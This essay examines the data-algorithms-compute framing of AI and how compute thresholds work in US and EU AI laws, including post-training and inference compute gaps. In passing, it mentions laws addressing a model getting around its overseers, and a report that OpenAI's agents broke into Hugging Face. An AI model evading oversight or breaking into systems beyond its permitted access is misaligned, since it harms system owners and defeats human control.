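# What the data, algorithms and compute framing leaves out of AI policy

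## The three inputs and why policy adopted them

The AI triad describes modern artificial intelligence as the product of three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations who later advised the Biden White House on AI, introduced it to policymakers in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published in August 2020 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Policy writers still plan around the triad. Several laws now use compute alone to define which AI models they cover, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Whether such a count misses too much of what makes an AI system capable or dangerous depends partly on what the three inputs include, and on why lawmakers chose compute, the input they could count.

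### Data, algorithms and compute

Buchanan summarized the idea in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Expert systems, an older kind of AI, relied instead on human knowledge that programmers wrote into the machine. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on what grandmasters had told its makers. A machine-learning system learns its task from examples. Buchanan acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the subject into data, algorithms and computing power, and he added the claim that this division would also be useful to policymakers.

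His main example was GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. The data were almost a trillion words, which the engineers filtered down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. The algorithm was a procedure for predicting the next word, with about 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. The compute was several days of arithmetic on high-performance machines. The system predicted a word, the algorithm measured the error, and small changes to the parameters made later predictions a little better. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies the term "algorithm" to everything from a model's architecture (the arrangement of its parameters) to the methods developers use to train it.

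Buchanan meant the triad as a guide to policy, and in 2020 he thought policymakers were focusing on the wrong parts of it. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, published in Foreign Affairs, he wrote that data and algorithms got enormous attention while compute was treated as "a boring commodity". China did well on data, which its bureaucracy collected in bulk, and its companies had made notable strides in algorithms, but it lagged in chips. His proposals were therefore nearly all about compute. He suggested that the United States and its allies could restrict exports of chips or of the machines that make them. He thought restricting the machines was more promising, because a ban on chips might simply help China build up its own industry. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the equipment market, and China was less likely to develop such equipment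 alone. He also wanted more research funding, support for Western chipmakers, and compute that university researchers could afford.

Other writers have proposed policies for the remaining two inputs, data and algorithms. *Bolstering U.S. AI Superiority* (Ritchie Frierson, 2024) advises the US Congress to pay for shared, labelled datasets in fields such as health and agriculture. Under algorithms, it recommends testing centres for military AI and easier visas for AI researchers. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) uses the three inputs as headings for planning how countries might fund local AI industries.

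The visas count against the charge that the triad forgets people. In the Foreign Affairs article, Buchanan also listed a lack of experienced engineers among the reasons China's chip industry had trailed for decades, and he argued for university compute on the grounds that academics need it to "train new experts". Ritchie Frierson, who takes the triad from Buchanan's CSET paper, places talent in its "algorithm leg". Sastry and colleagues write that people supply the expertise to "orchestrate" the triad, and they note on their diagram that all three inputs require human capital. CSET's *Reports* page lists talent first among the foundations of AI, ahead of data and computational power. A fairer complaint is that talent has no leg of its own. It contributes through the other inputs, so replacing those inputs with a quantity hides it.

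### How three inputs became one number

That replacement began with the empirical finding that a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as training compute grows. Researchers have measured this pattern, called a scaling law, across many training runs. For a language model, loss measures how badly it predicts text. The curve is roughly a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about the same proportion. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve, and forecast the loss of a much larger model before training it. This works well only if the added compute goes into a sensible mix of more parameters and more data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes these training laws as well understood, and reserves the term "new frontier" for gains from using more computation when a model runs.

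Buchanan had suspected that compute mattered, and the scaling laws convinced him. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, he said that a 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and the team that later founded the AI company Anthropic "put real math behind the intuition" that compute mattered. A small group in the White House shared his conviction and spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls on chips into place. By 2026 attention had shifted so completely to compute that even *The Data Crunch* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation paper in favour of opening government data to AI developers, called policymakers' focus on compute over data "justified".

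Export controls act on chips. Using compute to sort models takes a different measure: training compute, the total number of operations that it takes to train one model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual estimate for a language model needs only two facts about it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that developers split the training text into. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model first performs about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

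Take Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the same figure, taken from Meta's own report. One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Llama's total would therefore take 200,000 such chips a week, and more chips in practice, since they seldom reach their rated speed. This total puts the model above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

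The formula includes more of the triad than the phrase "compute threshold" suggests, because D is an amount of data and N is a fact about the model's design. But C only counts operations and doesn't measure the quality of the data, the design or the training method. A page of careful chemistry and a page of spam add the same number of operations if they have the same number of tokens. A model with half the parameters and twice the text has the same C, even if one of the two models turns out better. C also stays the same if a researcher finds a training method that produces a more capable model with the same number of operations.

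Training compute also grows very fast. The Foreign Affairs article gives GPT-3's training as 3,640 quadrillion calculations a second for a day, or about 3.1 × 10^23 in total. Llama 3.1 405B took roughly 120 times as much. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if current rates hold, the largest training runs of 2030 will use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, and energy and chip production seem unlikely to prevent this as long as investors keep paying. A compute threshold that only a few models exceed when lawmakers set it can soon be far below what the leading developers use.

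### Why compute appealed to regulators

The case for compute combines two easily confused arguments, one about chips and one about models. Sastry and colleagues make the argument about chips by rating each input to AI on four properties that would help a government control it: how easily an outsider can detect, withhold and measure it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute rates high on all four, and no other input rates high on any. Data and algorithms are both hard to detect. Talent rates in the middle on everything except ease of measurement, where it rates lowest of all.

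Large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, which makes it hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. Chips have known speeds, and an inspector can count them. Very few companies make them. On figures from 2020 to 2023, Taiwan's TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. The ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour compute governance, but the contrast between a physical good and a copyable one is hard to dispute. Talent's low mark for measurement helps explain why policymakers never chose to count people instead. Citation totals and similar measures are poor guides to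 a researcher's ability, and civil liberties rightly limit what a state may do to monitor or direct individuals.

Most of these properties belong to hardware, but a compute threshold applies to models. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip's capacity and a model's training compute are separate measures, though hardware records can help to check what a developer reports about a model. The threshold therefore needs its own defence, and Heim and Koessler give the fullest one. They argue that training compute tracks risk because more compute goes with lower loss, lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused and will have more people relying on it. Training compute is also easy to calculate and hard to game. A developer could tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little, but with a given method, cutting the compute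 means accepting a weaker model. A cloud provider can confirm the amount of compute without seeing the developer's data or design. And because compute is expensive, a threshold spares small firms. Assuming an optimistic price for renting chips, Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff.

Their most persuasive point is that developers can estimate the total compute for a large run before training begins, because they plan such runs carefully. A rule based on a model's measured abilities can't apply until there is a model to test, and one based on the number of users can't apply until the model is on the market. Some precautions are needed sooner, such as strong security during training to stop a thief from copying a powerful model.

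The claim that outsiders can trace compute has weakened somewhat. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates developers who spread a training run over many internet-linked sites, each too small to fall under a proposed monitoring scheme. In the simulation, 625 such sites reach the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. With fairly slow connections, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as it would at a single site, which would deter a business but perhaps not a determined government. This matters a good deal for a treaty that has to catch cheats, but much less for a law that covers large companies, which rent or build their data centres openly and report their own totals.

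Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because each step in their argument from compute to risk can fail. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least for a time, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well a society can defend itself. They therefore want to use compute only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would trigger notification, testing and a few precautions, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it orders a full risk assessment. They add that most requirements in a full body of AI law should not depend on training compute at all.

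This defence answers the simplest objection, that compute is not the same thing as danger, because a filter only has to select which models to test. It doesn't answer a narrower objection. A filter can select some harmless models, because testing will clear them, but it works badly if dangerous models fall below the threshold, where nobody is obliged to test them.

### Buchanan's view in late 2025

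Five years after the paper, Buchanan thought events had borne him out. He told ChinaTalk that he had arrived at the White House in 2021 with beliefs about the centrality of compute that he could not prove to anyone, and that these had since come true. Compute was "the fulcrum", and the scaling laws had held. He would have acted faster and more aggressively. (He also disclosed that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies.)

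He did not claim that compute is enough. Having more of it than China "buys us time", he said, and a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He divided the contest with China into making the best models, spreading them through the world, and using them in national security, and he thought compute really helps with the first. His analogy was the tank, which the British and French invented in the First World War and the Germans learned to use by the Second. He also worried that people were leaving the intelligence agencies, including some of those who understood the technology best.

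One of his regrets is relevant to any rule based on a technical quantity. His team had the right input, but he said the 2022 controls used the wrong measure of a chip. Given a second chance, he would have used performance density from the start, the measure the government adopted in 2023.

### Three senses of "left out"

People who say the framing leaves something out can mean quite different things, and a remedy for one complaint may not address another.

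Those who say the framing leaves something out may mean that it is not part of the triad at all. Skilled people are a clear example. In 2017 researchers at Google devised the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Sastry and colleagues point out that the researchers did this with about as much data and compute as had been available before. The design counts as an algorithm, but the ability to devise it is not data, an algorithm or compute, and counting operations more accurately would not capture it.

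Or they may mean that the triad is sound but the legal count misses or underweights part of it. Better algorithms are one example, since they make a model more capable without changing C. Another is inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example, with figures that are not measurements, of an ability that would take 10^26 operations of training if the model had to answer in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if it could reason at length or make many attempts. The extra work at inference is also compute, but all the thresholds that *Beyond Training* surveys count only training.

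The remaining complaint is about things that change a model's risk without changing its capability, such as who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. Suppose a company offers a model only through its own service, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Then a thief copies the parameters and posts them online. N, D and C stay the same, as does the model's score on any capability test, but the company can no longer deny anyone access. Replacing the compute threshold with a perfect measure of capability would not help a regulator detect this change in risk.

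## What the laws count, and what they require

Critics of compute thresholds tend to argue from an example. A developer finds a cheap way to make a model better at breaking into computers, the operation count hardly changes, and the critics conclude that the law has missed it. Written out in full, the argument needs three premises:

1. Some factor, such as a training method or a set of software tools, materially changes what a model can do or how much harm it may cause.
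2. The law's trigger, the condition that decides whether it applies, does not vary with that factor.
3. None of the law's duties, the things it requires of those it covers, reaches that factor.

If all three premises are true, the law misses the factor. Whether a factor matters is a question about technology, and the answer varies by factor. Anyone can check the premises about triggers and duties by reading the legal texts.

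A law's duties can address something that its threshold doesn't measure. European rules on drivers' hours apply mainly to lorries over 3.5 tonnes. A lorry's weight has nothing to do with how tired its driver is, but the rules address tiredness by requiring rest. Similarly, a law that uses training compute as a filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, can require the companies it selects to test their models, guard the parameters, or report on how their own staff use AI. Critics often skip the premise about duties and show only that an operation count ignores something important.

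This reply works only above the trigger. A company that has trained nothing over the threshold usually has no duties, so the premise about duties is automatically true for it. Each factor therefore raises two questions: do the duties address it in models the law covers, and can it make a model that the law doesn't cover dangerous? Duties also differ in strength, and a requirement to publish a policy on a risk is weaker than a requirement to reduce that risk.

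### The executive order and the California veto

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the figure of 10^26 operations, formally as a placeholder. The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which it defined partly as models that performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequences. They had to describe their training plans and how they protected the parameters, and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers probe a model for dangerous behaviour. These duties applied whether or not the company released the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

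California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a model would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 to reach the cost threshold. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

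Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main stated objection was that, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, yet applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of large systems.

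His point about small models is right, because SB 1047 imposed no duties for a small model unless it was derived from a covered model. But he did not discuss the duties for large models. The bill extended many of these to "covered model derivatives", which included modified copies and copies combined with other software. The safety protocol it required also had to address the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include giving a model access to tools. SB 1047 addressed scaffolding, the software around a model, more explicitly than any state law that followed it.

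### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and only as evidence of a model's capabilities. Article 51 puts a general-purpose model in a more strictly regulated class, models "with systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, from the Center for Data Innovation, explains that the developer can then try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones.

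The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 into the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria it should consider. The inputs on the list are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the training compute or its cost. The Commission may also look beyond inputs, at benchmark results, how autonomously the model works, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it. A model with 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The list covers much of what critics say the triad leaves out, although it does not name inference compute.

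So the premise about triggers does not hold for the EU Act as written. It could still be true in practice, because the power to designate a model has no effect until the Commission uses it.

Companies that modify someone else's model face another compute test. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, they take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the original model is in the stricter class and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP. A company that makes a model much more capable with fine-tuning that uses little compute stays well below both thresholds.

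### One definition in three states

Newsom signed California's replacement, SB 53, a year to the day after his veto. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

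SB 53 kept the threshold that Newsom had objected to but imposed lighter duties. It mainly requires companies to publish and report, and it has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing risky models. Developers of harmless large models therefore face a lighter burden, which partly addresses his complaint about stringent standards, but the change does nothing about dangerous small models. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

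New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used a different definition. It applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, however few operations it took.

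Hochul signed on condition that the legislature amend the Act. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced most of the text with California's and removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause. The Act now covers cheap runs over 10^26, but no longer covers models that inherit a large model's abilities at a small part of the cost. The amendments also changed the test for a large developer from compute to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The codified version, at Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

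Illinois copied the definition and the revenue tier in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights the Act's main addition, a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and some other duties start only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

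### The federal drafts

No federal law of this kind exists. In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares it with the state laws. The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold, but a company would also need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. A well-funded laboratory that had not yet sold anything could train a very large model and have no obligations under these provisions. For three years the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

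In July the sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the revenue condition for the lowest tier and adds a spending test to the upper ones. A large frontier developer must have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past three years. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending is a better sign than revenue of who is building powerful models, but the upper tiers require both, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned nothing would be in the lowest tier.

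LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and records no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), describes binding safeguards as stalled in Congress that month. The bill lapses if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

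| Text | Status, December 2026 | Compute trigger | Company size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26; 10^23 for mainly biological data | No test |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 and over $100 million in compute; separate test for fine-tuning | No test beyond training cost |
| EU AI Act | In force; model duties since August 2025 | 10^25, rebuttable; Commission can designate others | No revenue test; user numbers can count |
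| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26, including later training | Over $500 million revenue for stricter duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue for any duty, over $500 million for stricter ones |
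| FRONTIER Act | In committee | 10^26, including later training | Revenue and AI spending set the two upper tiers |

### How far the duties reach

The triggers handle post-training better than the other factors. If a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model in all three states. The EU count is wider, because a recital to the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. But these rules measure post-training only by the amount of computation it uses. If the same developer got the same improvement from 10^24 operations, the total would be 8.1 × 10^25 and the state laws would not apply.

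Above the threshold, California partly makes up for this by requiring a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a model. That phrase doesn't depend on the number of operations. A large developer decides what counts as substantial, but must explain how it decides in its published safety framework. Outsiders who modify a frontier model are probably exempt, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On its face, this excludes a start-up that downloads a huge model and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars.

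For inference compute and scaffolding, the premise about triggers holds almost everywhere. No text in the table counts the computation that a finished model uses, and only the EU's Annex XIII lets a regulator consider a model's tools when deciding whether to cover the model. The duties cover both factors, but loosely. Large developers in the three states must describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws don't specify how long the model may reason in those tests, how many attempts it gets, or what software it can use. A developer that tests a model without tools and then sells it with a full set of them may well comply, provided it didn't commit to more in its framework.

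SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If the model did materially contribute, the combination stays within the definition, so a developer can't dismiss a risk just because it needs scaffolding. The EU goes a little further. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, and the Act's voluntary code of practice calls for testing with scaffolding and tools that match the expected use.

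The argument from inputs is weakest on internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Training compute does not change when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research, so the trigger does not register that use. Yet the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the RAISE amendments, has the same rules on internal deployment as SB 53. A large developer must review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model extensively inside the company. It must manage the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and normally send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks every three months. The EU's trigger is more flexible, but its rules address internal use less directly. Its duties depend mainly on placing a model on the market, and another recital exempts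 some purely internal uses.

Some of the federal proposals would go beyond reporting. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only on a fresh finding.

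The state laws require large developers to describe how they secure a model's unreleased parameters. But theft of those parameters is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, or meets another of the laws' definitions of an incident. A company could therefore lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service without having a critical safety incident to report. The FRONTIER Act removes the injury condition. It also treats the deliberate release of parameters as a "substantial modification", which would require a new transparency report. Read literally, though, its definition of that term covers changes in how a developer deploys a model, so further training that doesn't change the deployment may not count.

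| Text | Post-training | Inference compute | Scaffolding | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | No express rule; test results due | No express rule | No express rule | Reports due whether or not the model was released |
| SB 1047 | Covers modified copies | No express rule | Covers copies combined with other software | Assessment due before use beyond training and testing |
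| EU AI Act | Counts it; one-third test for outside modifiers | Only through evaluations | Tools can count towards designation | Partly exempt |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Count it; new report after substantial modification | Only through the developer's framework | Only through the developer's framework | Framework and regular summaries |
| Great American AI Act | New report after substantial modification | Only through framework and audit | Only through framework and audit | Framework and reports |
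| FRONTIER Act | Counts it | Only through framework and audit | New features can require a new report | Framework, reports and emergency orders |

Much of this rests on documents that companies write themselves. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Both states then hold the company to what it wrote. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This approach does let a framework address a factor that no legislator had thought of, but it also makes a vague framework easier to obey than a precise one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed text, has the auditor check whether the developer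 substantially complied with the law's requirements, but not whether the framework was any good. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed reviewers to judge that, but only for very large developers.

The duties are even weaker for smaller companies. A frontier developer below the $500 million line does not have to produce a framework or summaries on internal use. It must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but in all three states only large developers face civil penalties for breaching these duties.

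Only SB 53's whistleblower protections extend below the compute threshold, because they refer to catastrophic risk from any "foundation model". An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer is therefore protected when reporting dangers in one of its smaller models, such as one distilled from its largest. The protections do not extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model, and Illinois did not copy the wider wording.

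### Who can change the threshold

The EU gave its regulator the most freedom. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and Article 51 mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. SB 1047 would also have let a state agency reset the operation counts from 2027, but not the $100 million condition.

The state laws that passed are more rigid. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can act on the advice. The department accepted comments until 1 June 2026. SB 53 directs it to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it. Heim and Koessler claim these same advantages for training compute, so a definition based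 on measured capability starts at a disadvantage. The department must also align with any federal definition to the extent that this fits the law's purposes.

New York's recommendations begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. New York also gave an office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, including additional reporting and publication requirements. Without a new legislative vote, the office could, for example, ask covered companies how much inference compute they allowed in their tests. Its power to implement the Act does not obviously include lowering the 10^26 threshold.

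The Great American AI Act would have federal officials recommend new definitions each year from 2028. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by regulation, but only to raise them. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold because it brings more ordinary models over 10^26 operations, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations. The bill would also bar states from adding their own obligations on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, so if it became law, only Congress could lower the threshold for those duties.

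## Post-training and better algorithms

After pre-training, a model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant. If someone asks it a question, it may reply with more questions, because in exam papers and quizzes one question often follows another. Developers correct this with further training. Until about 2024, that training used so little compute that people setting compute thresholds could ignore it. It now accounts for much of the best models' skill at mathematics and programming, and in some cases it uses most of the compute.

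### From text predictor to problem solver

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. The developer collects examples of good answers, and the model practises predicting them word by word, as it did with other text in pre-training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 13,000 demonstrations written by people. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that the fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent of the compute OpenAI had used for pre-training. Of the three inputs in the triad, this method relies mainly on data, in small, carefully chosen amounts.

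In reinforcement learning, the developer shows the model no answers. The model attempts a task, and the training procedure rewards good results. For mathematics and programming a computer can do the marking, which makes it possible to run the process millions of times. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the best-known example in January 2025, a model called R1-Zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how the company began with a pre-trained model and used no demonstrations at all. The training repeats a short cycle:

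1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with its reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer, and for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.
3. The algorithm compares the attempts at the same problem and adjusts the parameters so that the better ones become more likely.

During training, R1-Zero began to check its own work and to try a different approach when one failed, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

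This method draws on all three inputs. The algorithm is new, the data are problems whose answers can be checked, and most of the compute goes into generating text and training the model on it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts about 8 operations per parameter for each token of reinforcement learning, 2 to generate the token and 6 to learn from it, compared with 6 in pre-training. Using another model to mark the answers can add more. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which concerns models for robots, splits the compute budget into generating, scoring and updating, because two runs with the same total can divide it very differently and get different results.

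In distillation, the outputs of the stronger model, the "teacher", serve as training data for the weaker one, the "student". Only a large amount of somebody's compute could have produced that data, which is why distillation is a serious problem for a rule that counts operations.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with a five-point gain on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. To calculate it, researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C after applying the new method. They then estimate C′, the compute that a model without the method would need to reach the same score. The gain is C′ / C.

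Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and improves it by a method with a gain of 5. On the task in question, the model now performs like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, an amount over the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. If the method used 1 percent of the original compute, the compute counted under the laws rises only to 3.03 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

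Davidson and colleagues worked out gains for more than a dozen methods from results that other researchers had published. Most were above 5 and several above 20, and the extra training typically cost under 1 percent of pre-training. The following four change only the training, and leave the cost of running the model as it was:

| Method | Gain | Cost, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science papers | About 5 on general science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% |
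| Fine-tuning on explanations written by a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own programming solutions, after a computer has checked them | Over 22 on a programming test | About 0.04% |
| Demonstrations and human ratings (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | About 0.3% |

As the last row shows, a gain applies only to the task on which it was measured. InstructGPT became much better at what human raters were judging, which was also what OpenAI had trained it to do, but that did not make it equivalent to a model with 3,900 times the compute. It is also unsafe to multiply gains, because two methods that each give a gain of 5 on the same test may give much less than 25 together. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish, though they found too few studies to tell. The gain may also change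 with the size of the model. Where extra pre-training barely improves a score, any method that does improve it appears to give an enormous gain. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark, which they took as a sign that the formula had broken down.

The fact that gains vary by task offers limited reassurance for a law about catastrophic risk, because a model that improves only at finding flaws in software may still be one the law is meant to cover.

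### What reasoning training buys per operation

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI, writing with staff of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, applied this thinking to the laws. They argued that a combined count of pre-training and post-training operations mixes unlike things, because an operation spent on teaching a model to reason adds far more capability than another operation of pre-training. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which they believe the company built on its earlier model GPT-4o. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50 to 95 percent on hard school competition problems. They guess the additional training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Spending that 10 percent on more pre-training would, by definition, have given a gain of 1.1.

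Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* puts the actual gain on GPQA Diamond at a factor of about 9. Part of this gain comes from inference compute rather than training, because a reasoning model writes much more before it answers. Epoch tried to separate the two effects with a pair of Claude models from Anthropic, one of which can answer with or without a long period of reasoning. Training and longer reasoning contributed about equally, which means a factor of roughly 3 from each, so the gain from training alone is still well above 1.1. These estimates are very rough, and those for the Claude models range from 1 to 100.

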